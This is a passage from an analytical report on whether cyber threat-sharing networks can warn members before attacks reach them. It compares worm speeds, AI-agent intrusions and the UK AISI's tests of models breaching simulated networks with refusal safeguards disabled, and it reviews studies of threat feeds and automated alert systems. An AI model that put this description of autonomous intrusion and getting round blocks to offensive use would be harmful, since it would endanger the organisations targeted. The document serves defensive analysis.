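Hutchins also points out that language models are slow compared with ordinary code. The fastest produce about 400 tokens (word fragments) a second, and WannaCry could have infected hundreds of machines in the time a chatbot takes to answer "hello". Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Columbus that AI agents issue about 1,500 commands an hour, or one every 2.4 seconds, while a person at a keyboard issues dozens an hour. A machine infected by Slammer sent packets roughly 10,000 times as fast as AI agents issue commands. A command can achieve far more than a packet, but Hutchins is right about spreading speed, and a language model would not help an attacker who wants to reach every vulnerable machine in ten minutes.

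Agents are faster than people at the parts of an attack that used to need a person. Hutchins thinks a simple script could already find its way through most networks, and that criminals haven't written one because they succeed often enough by hand. That may be true of a typical network, but a script stops when it meets something its author did not foresee. The agent in Argentina took 29 seconds to find another way when it was blocked. In July 2026 an agent completed an attack on an Amazon decoy system in 12 minutes and 42 seconds, responding to each obstacle in under half a second, faster than any person could. Decoys are built to be attacked, so the total time is little guide to how long an attack on a defended company would take.

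### How many attackers use it

Hutchins's claim that few criminals use AI was fair when he made it. By 22 September, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and its allies had been warning about AI-enabled attacks for months, but attacks had not risen to match the record number of patches, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Rapid7 found that people still drive most of the attacks it tracks. In *Nowhere, man* (2026), the security company Sophos also reported no great change for practical defense.

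On 24 November the NCSC said that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Many of the attackers use free frameworks written for security testing, especially one called Artex, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. CrowdStrike said in October that it had already recorded three times as many intrusions by AI agents in the second half of 2026 as in the whole of the first half.

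The number of such cases is still small. In early September CrowdStrike had tracked 26 in 30 days, according to Nicole (2026), in *Agentic adversaries cut attacker intrusion times to minutes*. The company notifies its customers of more than 36,000 likely malicious incidents a year, or about 3,000 a month, according to Security Management's *Artificial Intelligence Is the Weapon and the Target, CrowdStrike Report Finds*. By that rough comparison, AI agents accounted for under 1 percent, although the two counts may not cover the same things. Comparisons with earlier years also need care because CrowdStrike's annual threat-hunting report used to count only intrusions by people at keyboards and now includes automated attacks, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026).

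### What the newest models can do alone

Hutchins bases part of his case on a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which reported in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had taken over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had deliberate weaknesses and no defenders. Hutchins calculated from the token budget that each success cost about $8,000 to $42,000, enough for a criminal to hire several people.

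Later results have overtaken that argument. A newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts on that network, and in 3 of 10 on a second one that no model had solved before, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. AISI had also estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling every 4.7 months. Both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. (The doubling concerns how much work a model can do without help. It does not mean that attacks take half as long.)

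On 1 December AISI published results from Zero Energy, a much harder simulated network with no planted way in. The models started with access to the network but no account on it, and had to obtain the password hash of the research systems' administrator. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every completed run (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026), while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The two Astra models completed 12 and 11 runs respectively (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The models tested their own hypotheses and built or repaired tools.

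*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. That is about a fiftieth of Hutchins's lowest estimate, for a harder target. The earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, needed 42.6 hours and $429. The fastest run overall took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Several conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that would make them refuse to do this for an ordinary customer. The network had automatic protection on its machines but no security team watching, and AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects password hashes and that Hutchins recommends. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The runs show that a model can break into a well-built network without human help if nobody interferes, but that it needs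 hours to do so. A security team that noticed the intrusion in the first hour would have had most of a day to stop it.

Criminals will get this ability when open models, which they can download, catch up with the best ones. In 2025, open models were 6 to 10 months behind on AISI's internal hacking tests. AISI has since measured a smaller gap, but cautions that open models may not match the best models' most recent jumps.

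### Minutes, hours or days

The table compares how fast each kind of attack moves with how quickly a warning must arrive to help most of the other potential victims. The last column is an estimate based on the evidence above.

| Attack | Pace between victims | Time a warning can take |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning worm, such as Slammer | Over 90 percent of victims in ten minutes | About a minute |
| Instructions passing between AI agents (simulated) | About thirty exchanges to reach nearly all | Minutes to days, depending on how often agents communicate |
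| Attack on a newly published flaw | Most observed exploitation within 48 hours | Hours, if members can patch as quickly |
| Worm in software packages | Hundreds of packages in one or more days | Hours |
| AI agents attacking many organizations at once | About thirty targets in one campaign | Hours, if an early victim notices |
| Criminals attacking one organization after another | Depends on the length of the list | A day or more |

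In 2003, worms that used no AI already spread faster than people could warn each other, and AI has not made the fastest worms any faster. AI matters more in slower attacks, where defenders used to have days to warn others. Those attacks moved slowly from one victim to the next largely because skilled attackers were scarce, and a gang with four of them could work on only a few networks at a time.

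Suppose a criminal attacks thirty companies and each attack takes 15.4 hours, the median in AISI's test. If the criminal attacks them one after another, the campaign lasts 19 days, and a warning that arrives a full day after the first attack began still reaches 28 companies before the criminal has started on them. If thirty copies of the agent run at once, at a cost of about $5,000, each attack takes just as long, but all of them finish after 15.4 hours. The credit union's warning took 410 minutes from the first sign of trouble. At that speed, one company would have to notice something within about eight and a half hours for the other 29 to hear of it before the attacks finish.

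The second change is that copies of the same attack may have less in common. An agent writes its commands for the particular network it is attacking, so two victims of one campaign may find different files, addresses and tools. Attacks varied before agents, since criminals have long been able to buy services that disguise their malware. In addition, 82 percent of the intrusions CrowdStrike detected in 2025 used no malware, so a network that shares only file fingerprints would have nothing to send about them. Feminella and Keyes call the hunt for a single indicator "a dead end", though their company sells an alternative.

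The NCSC finds that agents' activity is currently noisy and easy to detect because they search exhaustively, and that none of the weaknesses they exploit are new. Many attackers also run the same few frameworks, so a description of how Artex behaves could help organizations that face different attackers and have no indicators in common. The agency warns that agents may become harder to detect if developers of future frameworks prioritize stealth.

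## How long sharing takes in practice

The credit union's 410 minutes were hypothetical, but most real warnings that researchers have timed took longer. The measurements come mainly from 2018 to 2023, before criminals had AI agents, so they show how fast defenders used to move.

### A phishing campaign from first victim to last

Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Sunrise to Sunset*, timed phishing campaigns against one large financial company from October 2018 to September 2019. Many fake login pages load logos, fonts or scripts from the real company's servers, and some send victims on to the real site after taking their passwords. Each of these requests leaves an entry in the company's logs with the time and the address of the fake page. The researchers removed visits by automated scanners from these logs, then matched the remaining entries with lists of known phishing pages, the emails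 that had lured people there, and later fraud on the same accounts.

The logs recorded 4.8 million victims and 404,628 phishing addresses. The average campaign lasted 21 hours from the first victim's visit to the last. Anti-phishing organizations detected a campaign nine hours after the first visit on average, and the warnings built into web browsers peaked seven hours later, 16 hours into the campaign. About 62 percent of victims' visits came before detection, and at least 7 percent of the visitors later suffered fraud.

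Browser warnings involve about as few steps as sharing can. Once a page is on the list, the browser warns its user automatically, without any company having to read an alert or decide anything. Detecting the page took longer than spreading the warning. Criminals use cloaking on most phishing pages to delay detection, showing an error message or harmless text to any visitor that looks like a security scanner.

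The average is a poor guide to the largest tenth of campaigns, which accounted for 89 percent of the victims. Some of them stayed online for up to nine months. These campaigns lasted because the defenses kept failing against them, so faster distribution alone would not have helped much.

The study's method also misses some attacks. A fake page that keeps its own copy of the logo sends no request to the real company, and the company's logs caught only 39 percent of the known phishing hostnames aimed at it. Even so, the company could detect many attacks on its customers without a warning from anyone else, and it used the data to protect tens of thousands of accounts.

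### How late indicators appear

Measuring how quickly an indicator is shared is harder, because researchers need to know when the attack began. In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues estimated this for machines that scan the Internet for weak targets. From December 2017 to July 2018 they downloaded 47 feeds of network addresses and eight feeds of file fingerprints every hour. The feeds included free lists, commercial services and Facebook's ThreatExchange, where hundreds of companies pooled data. They compared the feeds with a network telescope, a block of more than 16 million mostly unused addresses that records incoming traffic. A machine that scans the whole Internet hits the telescope soon after it starts.

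In most feeds, the median scanning address appeared one to three days after the telescope first detected it. The slowest feed took almost nine days. A few addresses appeared before the telescope detected them, and in two feeds more than 10 percent did. Feed size made no clear difference, since some small feeds were as quick as much larger ones.

Indicators for newly published software flaws can take longer. In *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2024), Kodituwakku, Xu and colleagues tracked six critical flaws from 2023 across 16 providers. The first addresses or domains linked to each flaw appeared 2, 2, 3, 8, 12 and 30 days after its disclosure. The 30-day case was MOVEit Transfer, a file-transfer program. Within five days of the first indicators, providers had published 98 percent of the 149 addresses they would eventually list.

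Six flaws are a small sample. The delay is also measured until a provider links an address to the flaw, and the same address may have been in a feed earlier without that label. But the delays look long compared with CrowdStrike's finding that most of the exploitation it observed in early 2026 came within 48 hours of the release of attack code.

Threat data often arrives late even when it is shared in machine-readable formats. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*, collected about six million records in one such format, STIX, from ten public sources, covering October 2014 to April 2023. New records tended to follow public reports of an incident by two to four days, although the statistical link was weak. About 72 percent of web addresses appeared on or before the day they reached VirusTotal, a service that checks files and links with dozens of antivirus scanners.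 File fingerprints appeared much later than on VirusTotal, which makes many of them useless for prevention. Jin and colleagues cite earlier research in which 54 percent of malware samples were active for only 24 hours.

Paying more for threat intelligence does not seem to make it arrive sooner. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading vendors in a part of the market where subscriptions cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. When both vendors listed the same indicator, the second did so more than a month after the first on average. That average comes from only 44 cases, so the exact figure means little. One customer, who led threat intelligence at an oil and gas company, told the researchers that contacts in the same industry often had information earlier than the paid providers. This supports the case for ISACs, though it is only one person's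 experience.

| What the researchers timed | Period | Typical delay | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phishing victim to detection | 2018–19 | 9 hours | Oest and colleagues |
| Detection to peak of browser warnings | 2018–19 | 7 hours | Oest and colleagues |
| First scan seen to entry in a feed | 2018 | 1 to 3 days | Li and colleagues |
| Public incident report to STIX record | 2014–23 | 2 to 4 days | Jin and colleagues |
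| Disclosure of a flaw to first linked indicator | 2023 | 2 to 30 days | Kodituwakku and colleagues |
| First vendor's entry to second vendor's | 2013–18 | Over a month | Bouwman and colleagues |

Most of these times end when someone publishes the indicator. Except with browsers, recipients then need more time to decide to act and to carry out that decision. Even the phishing warnings, at 16 hours, would be too slow for the thirty simultaneous AI attacks imagined earlier, which finish after 15.4 hours.

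### How much each feed misses

Many warnings never reach a given organization, because its feeds do not contain them. Li and colleagues found that 73 percent of scanning addresses appeared in only one feed. The share was 88 percent for machines that guess passwords and over 97 percent for the other categories, such as spam and malware servers. Data from 2016 showed the same pattern.

All the scanning feeds together listed 1.7 percent of the 20.7 million scanning addresses that the telescope recorded in three months. They listed about 10 percent of the busiest machines, those that probed more than 10,000 telescope addresses in a day.

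The two expensive vendors' data also overlapped little. Bouwman and colleagues compared 22 attacker groups that both vendors claimed to track. On average, 2.5 percent of the file fingerprints for these groups, 2.8 percent of the network addresses and 4.0 percent of the domains appeared in both vendors' data. Each vendor probably sees few attacks beyond those on its own customers, so two companies that face the same group but use different vendors may get almost entirely different lists.

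An organization can subscribe to more feeds, but it then has more entries to check and more false positives. Measuring a network by speed alone also overstates how useful it is, because a feed that delivers every entry within a minute doesn't help against attacks it never lists.

### How soon an indicator spoils

IT-ISAC, the center for the information technology industry, warns in *The 2026 Threat Shift* (2026) that indicators "spoil quickly." Network addresses spoil faster than file fingerprints, because an address may pass to someone else within days, while a malicious file keeps the same fingerprint.

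Iklody, Wagener and colleagues (2018), in *Decaying Indicators of Compromise*, proposed a formula for this. They work on MISP, an open-source platform on which organizations share threat data. Each indicator starts with a score that reflects how far its recipients trust the source, and the score then falls with time:

score = base × (1 − (t/τ)^(1/δ))

Here t is the time since someone last saw the indicator in use, τ is the time at which it should expire, and δ controls how the score falls over time. For example, a network address with a base score of 80, a lifetime of seven days and a δ of 0.3 still scores almost 80 after one day, then 54 after five days, 32 after six and zero after seven.

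The slow start and steep drop match how attackers tend to behave. In the first hours they are probably still using the address. As more members block it, the attack stops working and they move on, and the block may then affect an innocent new owner of the address.

*Learning When to Say Goodbye* (Tostes, Ventura and colleagues, 2023) covers about 14 million indicators from a company with more than 300,000 employees, dating from September 2018 to September 2020. Only 5,789 of them, about one in 2,400, ever matched anything in the company's systems.

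Of the indicators that matched, 43 percent first did so on the day they were created and 9 percent on the day before. For about half of the useful indicators, a one-day delay would have been enough to miss the first contact. The rest allowed far more time. The average gap between creation and first match was 83 days, and some indicators first matched more than a year after they were created. The study covers a single company, and a match is not always an attack, but it suggests that a warning loses roughly half its value in the first day and keeps much of the rest for months.

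Keeping every indicator forever takes money and analysts' time. Catching every match in the data would have required watching each indicator for 724 days. For indicators from emails, 38 days were enough to catch 90 percent of the matches.

### Why people stay in the chain

In March 2020, volunteers in the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition began collecting reports of pandemic-themed attacks and publishing a free blocklist, with the aim of sharing threat information quickly and openly. Over 4,000 people and organizations joined within three months, according to *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022).

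Volunteers checked the first submissions by hand, and the organizers later automated the work with VirusTotal. If ten or more of its scanners flagged a domain, it went on the blocklist. A person reviewed domains with between four and ten hits, and the organizers dropped the rest. The rule kept false positives rare but also rejected most new information, because ten scanners flag a domain only when it is already well known. About 5 percent of the domains members submitted through the main sharing group reached the list.

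Browsers, domain registrars or other existing defenses had acted against 58 percent of the listed domains before the coalition listed them. Among the pandemic-related domains the share was only 25 percent, so a community with a narrow subject may well get ahead of general defenses. To relieve the bottleneck in checking, the organizers released a tool in June that let any member help, but activity had already peaked.

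Checking is hard to skip because feeds contain errors. Li and colleagues found addresses belonging to GitHub, Dropbox and Bing in feeds of malicious network addresses, and 21 of their 47 address feeds included at least one popular website. A company that loaded such a feed straight into its firewall could have cut its staff off from tools they needed.

Social media is even less reliable for some types of indicator. In *Can Twitter Be Used to Acquire Reliable Alerts Against Novel Cyber Attacks?*, Arikkat, Vinod P. and colleagues (2023) checked indicators from 58,769 tweets posted in the first half of 2021 against established threat databases. The databases confirmed 98 percent of the file fingerprints but only 57 percent of the domains, 47 percent of the web addresses and 29 percent of the network addresses. Some of the unconfirmed entries may have been attacks that no database had yet recorded,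 which software would miss if it accepted only confirmed entries. If it accepted every entry, it would block many innocent addresses.

Many shared records also need a human reader. Jin and colleagues found that more than half of the STIX indicators gave their information in ordinary prose, and only 0.09 percent contained a rule that detection software could run.

Analysts' time is the scarce resource, according to 14 security professionals whom Bouwman and colleagues interviewed in 2019 for *A different cup of TI?*. All worked for organizations that bought threat intelligence. They preferred small, selective sources to large ones and seldom worried about what a small source might miss. The head of security operations at an Internet provider said one paid source had "negative value" because staff spent their time on its false alarms. An analyst at a bank tended to ignore a group that sent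 frequent emails but was likely to look into a message from one that wrote twice a year.

Trust also declines as a network grows. In 2012 the members of a MISP community for private companies in Luxembourg knew one another, and each could judge a report by its sender. By January 2018, according to Iklody and colleagues, the community had 1,646 users from 845 organizations, and members could no longer do this. Their needs also differed, since members who blocked attacks automatically wanted no false positives, while researchers tracking attackers wanted all the data, including the mistakes.

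The ISAC leaders who spoke at the March 2026 conference put trust and quality ahead of automation. Pam Lindemoen of the retail and hospitality ISAC feared that lower-quality automated alerts would make members lose trust in the centers, Cybersecurity Dive reported. John Denning, the security chief of FS-ISAC, said that trust becomes valuable when members act on it, and that FS-ISAC focuses on advice they can carry out. Denise Anderson of Health-ISAC was more open to using AI to remove noise. The National Council of ISACs, which Anderson chairs, was considering a working group on how to use AI responsibly.

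The three ISAC leaders offered no figures, and their organizations depend on members who value human judgment. But the professionals in the 2019 interviews did ignore sources that wasted their time, as the leaders predicted. That is a sound reason to check alerts that people will read, but a weaker reason to delay every alert, since members could choose to receive unchecked indicators separately and use them only to watch for suspicious traffic.

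### Automated Indicator Sharing

The US government tried to remove people from the middle of the chain with Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free exchange that the Department of Homeland Security opened to companies in 2016. A participant's software submits an indicator in STIX format over TAXII. The system strips out personal data and sends the indicator to the other participants, naming the sender only if the sender agrees. In the credit union example, AIS would replace most of the checking and distribution, which together took 80 minutes.

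The department's inspector general reported in 2020 that AIS gained participants and indicators during 2017 and 2018 but made limited progress on quality, partly because few participants contributed anything. The auditors later found that most entries lacked the background a recipient would need to act. In September 2024, they reported that the number of indicators shared fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency stopped contributing over security concerns.

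The 2020 coalition also relied on a few members. Of the 738 people in its main sharing group, 47 submitted indicators, and ten of those people supplied 90 percent of the indicators. Faster software does not fix this imbalance, which leaves an exchange vulnerable if one large contributor quits.

### Law, money and deadlines

A lawyer's review took 150 of the credit union's 410 minutes. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was meant to shorten such reviews. It protects companies from lawsuits over indicators they share under its rules, exempts that sharing from antitrust law, and keeps what they send to the government out of public records requests. In return, companies must remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat.

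Congress set a ten-year limit on the law, and it lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it in November, but only until the end of January 2026. Short extensions like this can slow sharing even when nobody sues, because a cautious lawyer first has to check whether the protection applies that day.

Funding affects who receives warnings. The Multi-State ISAC serves state and local governments, including many towns and school districts that have no security staff. The federal government cut its funding in March 2025 and ended its support that September, and the center turned to membership fees. The places least able to pay these fees often most need outside help detecting attacks.

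Other laws force victims to report, and their deadlines are easy to mistake for a warning system:

- CIRCIA, a US law from 2022, gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. It leaves the details to a rule from CISA.
- NIS2, a European Union directive for sectors such as energy, transport and health, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report about a month later.
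- DORA, the EU's regulation for financial firms, requires a first notice within four hours of the firm classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after the firm becomes aware of it.

Lawmakers wrote these deadlines to inform authorities, not to stop an attack in progress. Each deadline starts when the victim learns of the incident, so it excludes the time taken to notice the attack, which was nine hours in the phishing study. The report goes first to an authority, which then needs more time to warn others. A firm could meet a 24-hour deadline and still report after the average phishing campaign had ended.

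### What a late warning can still do

Descriptions of attack methods stay useful longer than lists of attackers' addresses. IT-ISAC's main example from 2026 is ClickFix, in which a web page shows a fake fault, such as a broken video, and tells the visitor to fix it by pasting text into the computer's command window. The text is the attacker's code. The security company ESET counted 517 percent more of these attacks in the first half of 2025 than in late 2024, and a further 108 percent rise in the first half of 2026. State-backed groups from Russia, North Korea and Iran use the method, and so do ransomware gangs. A company that warned its employees a month late would still have been ahead of most of the attacks, and the warning only needs to tell them never to paste a command that a web page gives them.

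Knowing who is attacking also stays useful. IT-ISAC recorded 4,272 ransomware attacks from January to July 2026, and ten of the 108 groups carried out 59 percent of them. A good description of how those ten groups work would be relevant to more than half of the attacks, even if each victim saw different files and addresses.

Many recipients use reports for decisions that can wait a few days. Nine of the 14 professionals in the 2019 interviews used threat intelligence to understand the dangers their organization faced, five to inform business decisions, and four to train employees. Old indicators can also uncover an intrusion that nobody noticed at the time. At the company with 300,000 employees, the first matches for some indicators dated from a day before those indicators existed. The company found them because its systems could search past logs.

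Members of a network can also send help. In 2012, hackers linked to Iran flooded the websites of US banks with traffic and mistakenly hit a small community bank in the Midwest that had the same name as a large one. Anderson told the March 2026 panel that other FS-ISAC members sent staff to the bank and helped it restart operations.

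## Warnings that a machine can check

Human checks slow warnings down, but they also protect members from false ones. If every member's software blocked whatever the latest warning named, an attacker could cut the real payroll company off from all its customers by reporting it as a fraud.

Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues (2005) argued in *Vigilante* that nobody would deploy automatic defenses against worms unless false positives were extremely rare. In a longer 2008 article on the same system, Costa and colleagues described how attackers can cause false positives without joining a network. Some defenses block any machine that scans for targets, so an attacker can scan with a forged sender address, and the defenses will block the address's real owner. Others turn the traffic that reaches a decoy machine into a signature, so an attacker can send the decoy harmless traffic and make the defenses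 block that traffic everywhere.

### Replaying the attack

Vigilante's solution is the self-certifying alert, a warning with a proof that the receiver can check by machine without trusting the sender. The proof is a recording of the attack, which the receiver can replay against a copy of its own software to see whether the attack works.

The process starts at a detector, a machine that runs the vulnerable program and tracks every byte from the network as it moves through the computer's memory. Normally the program treats those bytes as data, such as a customer's query. If the program is about to run them as instructions, or let them determine which instruction comes next, an outsider is taking control and the detector stops the program. This catches attacks on flaws that nobody knew about, but the tracking slows the program too much for a busy database. A machine that doesn't need the database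 can instead run a tracked copy as a decoy, where the slowness doesn't matter because there are no real customers.

The detector then finds the message that caused the trouble and puts it in an alert. The alert for Slammer is 457 bytes long. It identifies the program (a version of Microsoft SQL Server), includes Slammer's 376-byte message, and gives the position in the message of the address that determines what the program does next.

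The receiver tests the alert on a copy of its own SQL Server inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer sealed off from the real one. It replaces the address in the message with the address of a harmless function that only reports that it has run, then sends the message to the copy. If the function runs, an attacker could have run any code in its place, so the receiver's software is vulnerable. If the function doesn't run within a time limit, the receiver discards the alert. The detector performs the same test before sending an alert, which removes its own false alarms.

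Relay machines forward an alert to all their neighbors only after checking it themselves, and they limit how many alerts they will check from any one neighbor. Together, these rules make it hard for infected machines to bury real alerts under fake ones. Every machine also needs a certificate from a central authority, which keeps an attacker from joining thousands of times under different names. Members therefore have to trust the authority but not each other.

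Once a receiver has confirmed an alert, it pauses its real program and replays the attack again, recording each condition the message had to meet to reach the flaw. It then uses those conditions as a filter. For Slammer, the filter drops any message that begins with the byte 04 and contains no zero byte before the position of the critical address. Every variant of the attack has to match this pattern, and the filter has no false positives.

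| Step | Slammer | Blaster | Code Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the alert | 18 | 206 | 2,667 |
| Check the alert | 10 | 18 | 75 |
| Build the filter | 24 | 273 | 3,402 |
| First contact to confirmed alert, through three relays | 79 | 305 | 3,044 |

*Average times in milliseconds on desktop computers of 2005. Blaster was a worm that attacked Windows in 2003.*

Costa and colleagues also simulated outbreaks among 500,000 machines, 1,000 of which were relays. One in a thousand susceptible machines was a detector. An alert reached nearly all the vulnerable machines about 2.5 seconds after a worm first hit a detector, and each of the three worms infected less than 5 percent of them. This held even when infected machines flooded the relays with fake alerts.

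Most of those infections happen before any alert exists. With one detector per thousand, a worm hits about a thousand susceptible machines before it meets a detector, or 1.3 percent of Slammer's 75,000. In the next 2.5 seconds, Slammer's infections grow by about a third. A worm eight times as fast would grow tenfold in that time, and the simulated defense was less effective at that speed. The alert would come too late for the flash worm that reached 95 percent of its targets in 510 milliseconds.

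### What a replay cannot prove

A successful replay proves that an attacker can take over the program. It doesn't prove that anyone is attacking, but the receiver hardly needs that proof, because the filter blocks only messages that would exploit the flaw. A replay can also fail when the warning is true, because some attacks work only if parts of the program happen to run in a particular order, and the copy may run them in a different one.

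A more serious limit is that many attacks do not exploit a software flaw. If the bank replayed the payroll email that fooled the credit union's clerk, it would see a mail program displaying an email normally. The email is a scam because the payroll company did not send it and does not own the linked page. No test inside a sealed-off computer can establish that. Software can check related facts, such as the age of the domain, but a day-old domain is only a reason for suspicion. It is just as hard to prove that a login used a stolen password, because the password is correct. Most intrusions CrowdStrike detects involve no malware. Some of these may have begun with a software flaw, but alerts of this type would probably miss most of them.

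Each alert also contains a working attack. That does little harm once a worm is loose, since every victim already has a copy. But if the flaw is still secret, anyone who leaks the alert gives attackers a way to exploit it. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) describes a partial solution for programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain. A zkEVM runs such a program and produces a short mathematical proof that the run followed the rules. The finder of a flaw can use one to prove, without revealing the steps, that an attack would empty an account. The proof gives the program's owner good reason to pay a reward or take action, but nobody can build a filter from it, because a filter needs the hidden steps.

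Proof has become more important now that AI models write reports of software flaws in bulk. *Ulysses* (2026), which presents a tool for building working attacks on web applications, describes AI-generated reports that were fluent and plausible but lacked any proof that the flaw was real. It estimates that roughly half of the advisories it sampled had no working exploit. In May 2026 GitHub changed its reward program for reports of software flaws to reduce AI-generated and low-effort submissions. Asking a model to judge its own findings is unreliable, because even with a trial attack it can be hard to tell whether the flaw caused what happened. Vigilante avoids this problem by checking whether its harmless function runs.

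### Waiting for more reports

Where proof is impossible, a receiver can wait until several others report the same attack. Nojiri, Rowe and Levitt proposed such a rule, the Friends protocol, in *Cooperative Response Strategies for Large Scale Attack Mitigation* (2003). They expected most organizations to refuse to block traffic automatically on a competitor's advice, but thought close business partners might agree to it, so each member exchanges warnings with only a limited number of partners. Each warning raises a member's alert level. Once the level passes a threshold, the member blocks the suspicious traffic and warns its own partners. It stops blocking after it has seen no worm activity for a while.

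The simulation had 729 members with eight vulnerable machines each. Each warning a member received added three points toward a threshold of seven, so the member acted on the third warning. The worm infected under 20 percent of the machines when each member had 16 partners, and nearly half when each had eight. The worm stopped spreading after 15 time steps, but members kept blocking for almost 90.

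The researchers then tested a false alarm that 5 percent of members raised at once. With a threshold of five, nearly 75 percent of all members blocked harmless traffic, and with a threshold of ten almost none did. The results differ so much because every member that passes the threshold warns others. If each member has 16 partners and each warning adds three points, as in the main simulation, about 19 percent of members would receive the two warnings needed to pass five, and their own warnings would push many more over. Fewer than 1 percent would receive the four warnings needed to pass ten, so the alarm would die out.

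A high threshold delays the response to a real attack. If a fixed share of victims sends warnings, a member that waits for four warnings instead of one will act when the attack has four times as many victims. That is two doublings later, or about 17 seconds for Slammer and 74 minutes for Code Red at their published doubling times. The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition had the same problem with its ten-scanner rule.

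*Analyzing Cooperative Containment of Fast Scanning Worms* (Kannan, Subramanian and colleagues, 2005) studied the trade-off on a larger scale, modeling 100,000 networks, each with a firewall that looks for signs of infection in outgoing traffic. A firewall may report only an infection in its own network, so a malicious one cannot accuse anyone else. Receivers send a challenge to confirm that the report came from that firewall. An infected network's firewall also marks suspicious outgoing packets, so the worm's own traffic carries the warning, which spreads faster when the worm does.

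The simulated worm could infect 99 percent of two million vulnerable machines in 0.6 seconds. The firewalls took an average of 0.2 seconds to detect an infection. If the firewalls acted alone, about 20 percent of the networks would escape. When they cooperated, over 95 percent of the participating networks escaped, even if only 10 percent of all networks took part. Networks that did not take part could still infect one another.

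Kannan and colleagues argue that a threshold is necessary even if every firewall is honest, because a few true reports may describe a local outbreak that threatens nobody else. A threshold also limits the harm dishonest members can do, since they can set off a false alarm only if there are enough of them to reach it. When the researchers raised the threshold from 100 reports to 1,000, containment fell by as much as 30 percent. Containment was more sensitive to the threshold than to any other setting they had tested up to that point.

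Attackers who have taken over some members can send as many reports as they like. *COVERAGE*, by Anagnostakis, Greenwald and colleagues, therefore has members poll others at random instead of waiting for reports. An attacker cannot influence whom they poll. Members trust their own observations most, then those of the members they poll, and unsolicited claims least. If someone claims that a worm is attacking a quarter of the Internet, a member can test the claim by polling 20 others. If it is true, there is an 80 percent chance that between three and seven of them have seen an attack.

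Anagnostakis and colleagues compared COVERAGE with the Friends protocol in a simulation of 100,000 local networks. COVERAGE reacted more slowly to fast worms by design, which makes it harder to fool. The simulation also put it at a disadvantage by assuming that it was handling other attacks at the same time, while Friends faced only one. COVERAGE detected slow worms earlier, and false alarms caused far less needless scanning than under Friends. With more frequent polling, it also held fast worms to a lower peak than Friends did, but it needed more messages. False reports still weakened its defense. When 4 percent of members sent them, the real worm infected about twice as many machines as when nobody did.

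Both protocols can be used alongside other defenses. Other researchers later argued that warnings between peers work much better when combined with limits on how fast a machine may open new connections.

### One vendor for everyone

Many companies already get faster warnings from their security vendor. Software on each customer's machines sends the vendor data about unfamiliar files and unusual activity, and the vendor's servers analyze it to determine what to block. After one detection, the vendor can block the same file or address for every customer. This removes most of the six steps, because the customer agreed to share data in its contract, the vendor does the checking, and the machines apply blocks automatically. Nadir Izrael of the security company Armis claims in SecurityWeek's *The New Rules of Engagement* that when one organization meets a new attack, all the others benefit "within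 seconds, not days". Izrael gives no measurements, and Armis sells security products. A vendor could plausibly distribute a block within seconds of recognizing an attack, but recognizing it may take much longer.

In return, customers give up the ability to test each alert on their own software, which Vigilante's receivers have. They depend on the vendor being right, and a mistake reaches them as fast as a warning. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its detection data that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which was too late for the machines that had already loaded it.

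A vendor also sees mainly the attacks on its own customers, so they miss much of what other vendors know. An ISAC can help by passing warnings between companies that use different vendors. Attackers may also be able to obtain a popular product and practice against it. An attack that gets past the product in one company is likely to get past it in others.

### Attacks that change shape

A warning helps only if the next target can recognize the same attack. A file fingerprint is a number calculated from the file's contents, and changing one byte of the file produces a different number. A language model can write a new program that does the same job, and an agent could do this for every target. Members who share a fingerprint would then be blocking a file that nobody will send again. Few intrusions have involved AI agents so far, so most shared fingerprints have not lost their value for this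 reason.

Researchers faced the same problem with worms that rewrote themselves. Several early systems searched suspicious traffic for a string of bytes that all copies of a worm had in common, but a worm could change almost all of its bytes from one copy to the next. Polygraph looked for several short strings instead of one, but other researchers then showed that fake traffic could prevent it from reliably producing useful signatures. Costa and colleagues built Vigilante's filters from the vulnerable program instead. An attacker can change any byte of the message but can't change the program, so the message still has to meet the program's conditions to reach the flaw.

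This works only as well as the filter describes those conditions. The Slammer filter caught every variant, but the Code Red filter could miss versions that shifted part of the message or inserted certain characters. An attack that exploited a different flaw would avoid the filter.

| What members share | What an attacker must change to avoid it | How a receiver can check it |
|---|---|---|
| File fingerprint | One byte of the file | Look it up in other scanners |
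| Network address or domain | The server or the name | Ask whether other members have seen it |
| String of bytes from the attack | The way the code is written | Test it on ordinary traffic |
| Software flaw | The flaw, or the route to it | Replay the attack |
| Behavior | The method | Compare it with past activity, usually with a person's help |

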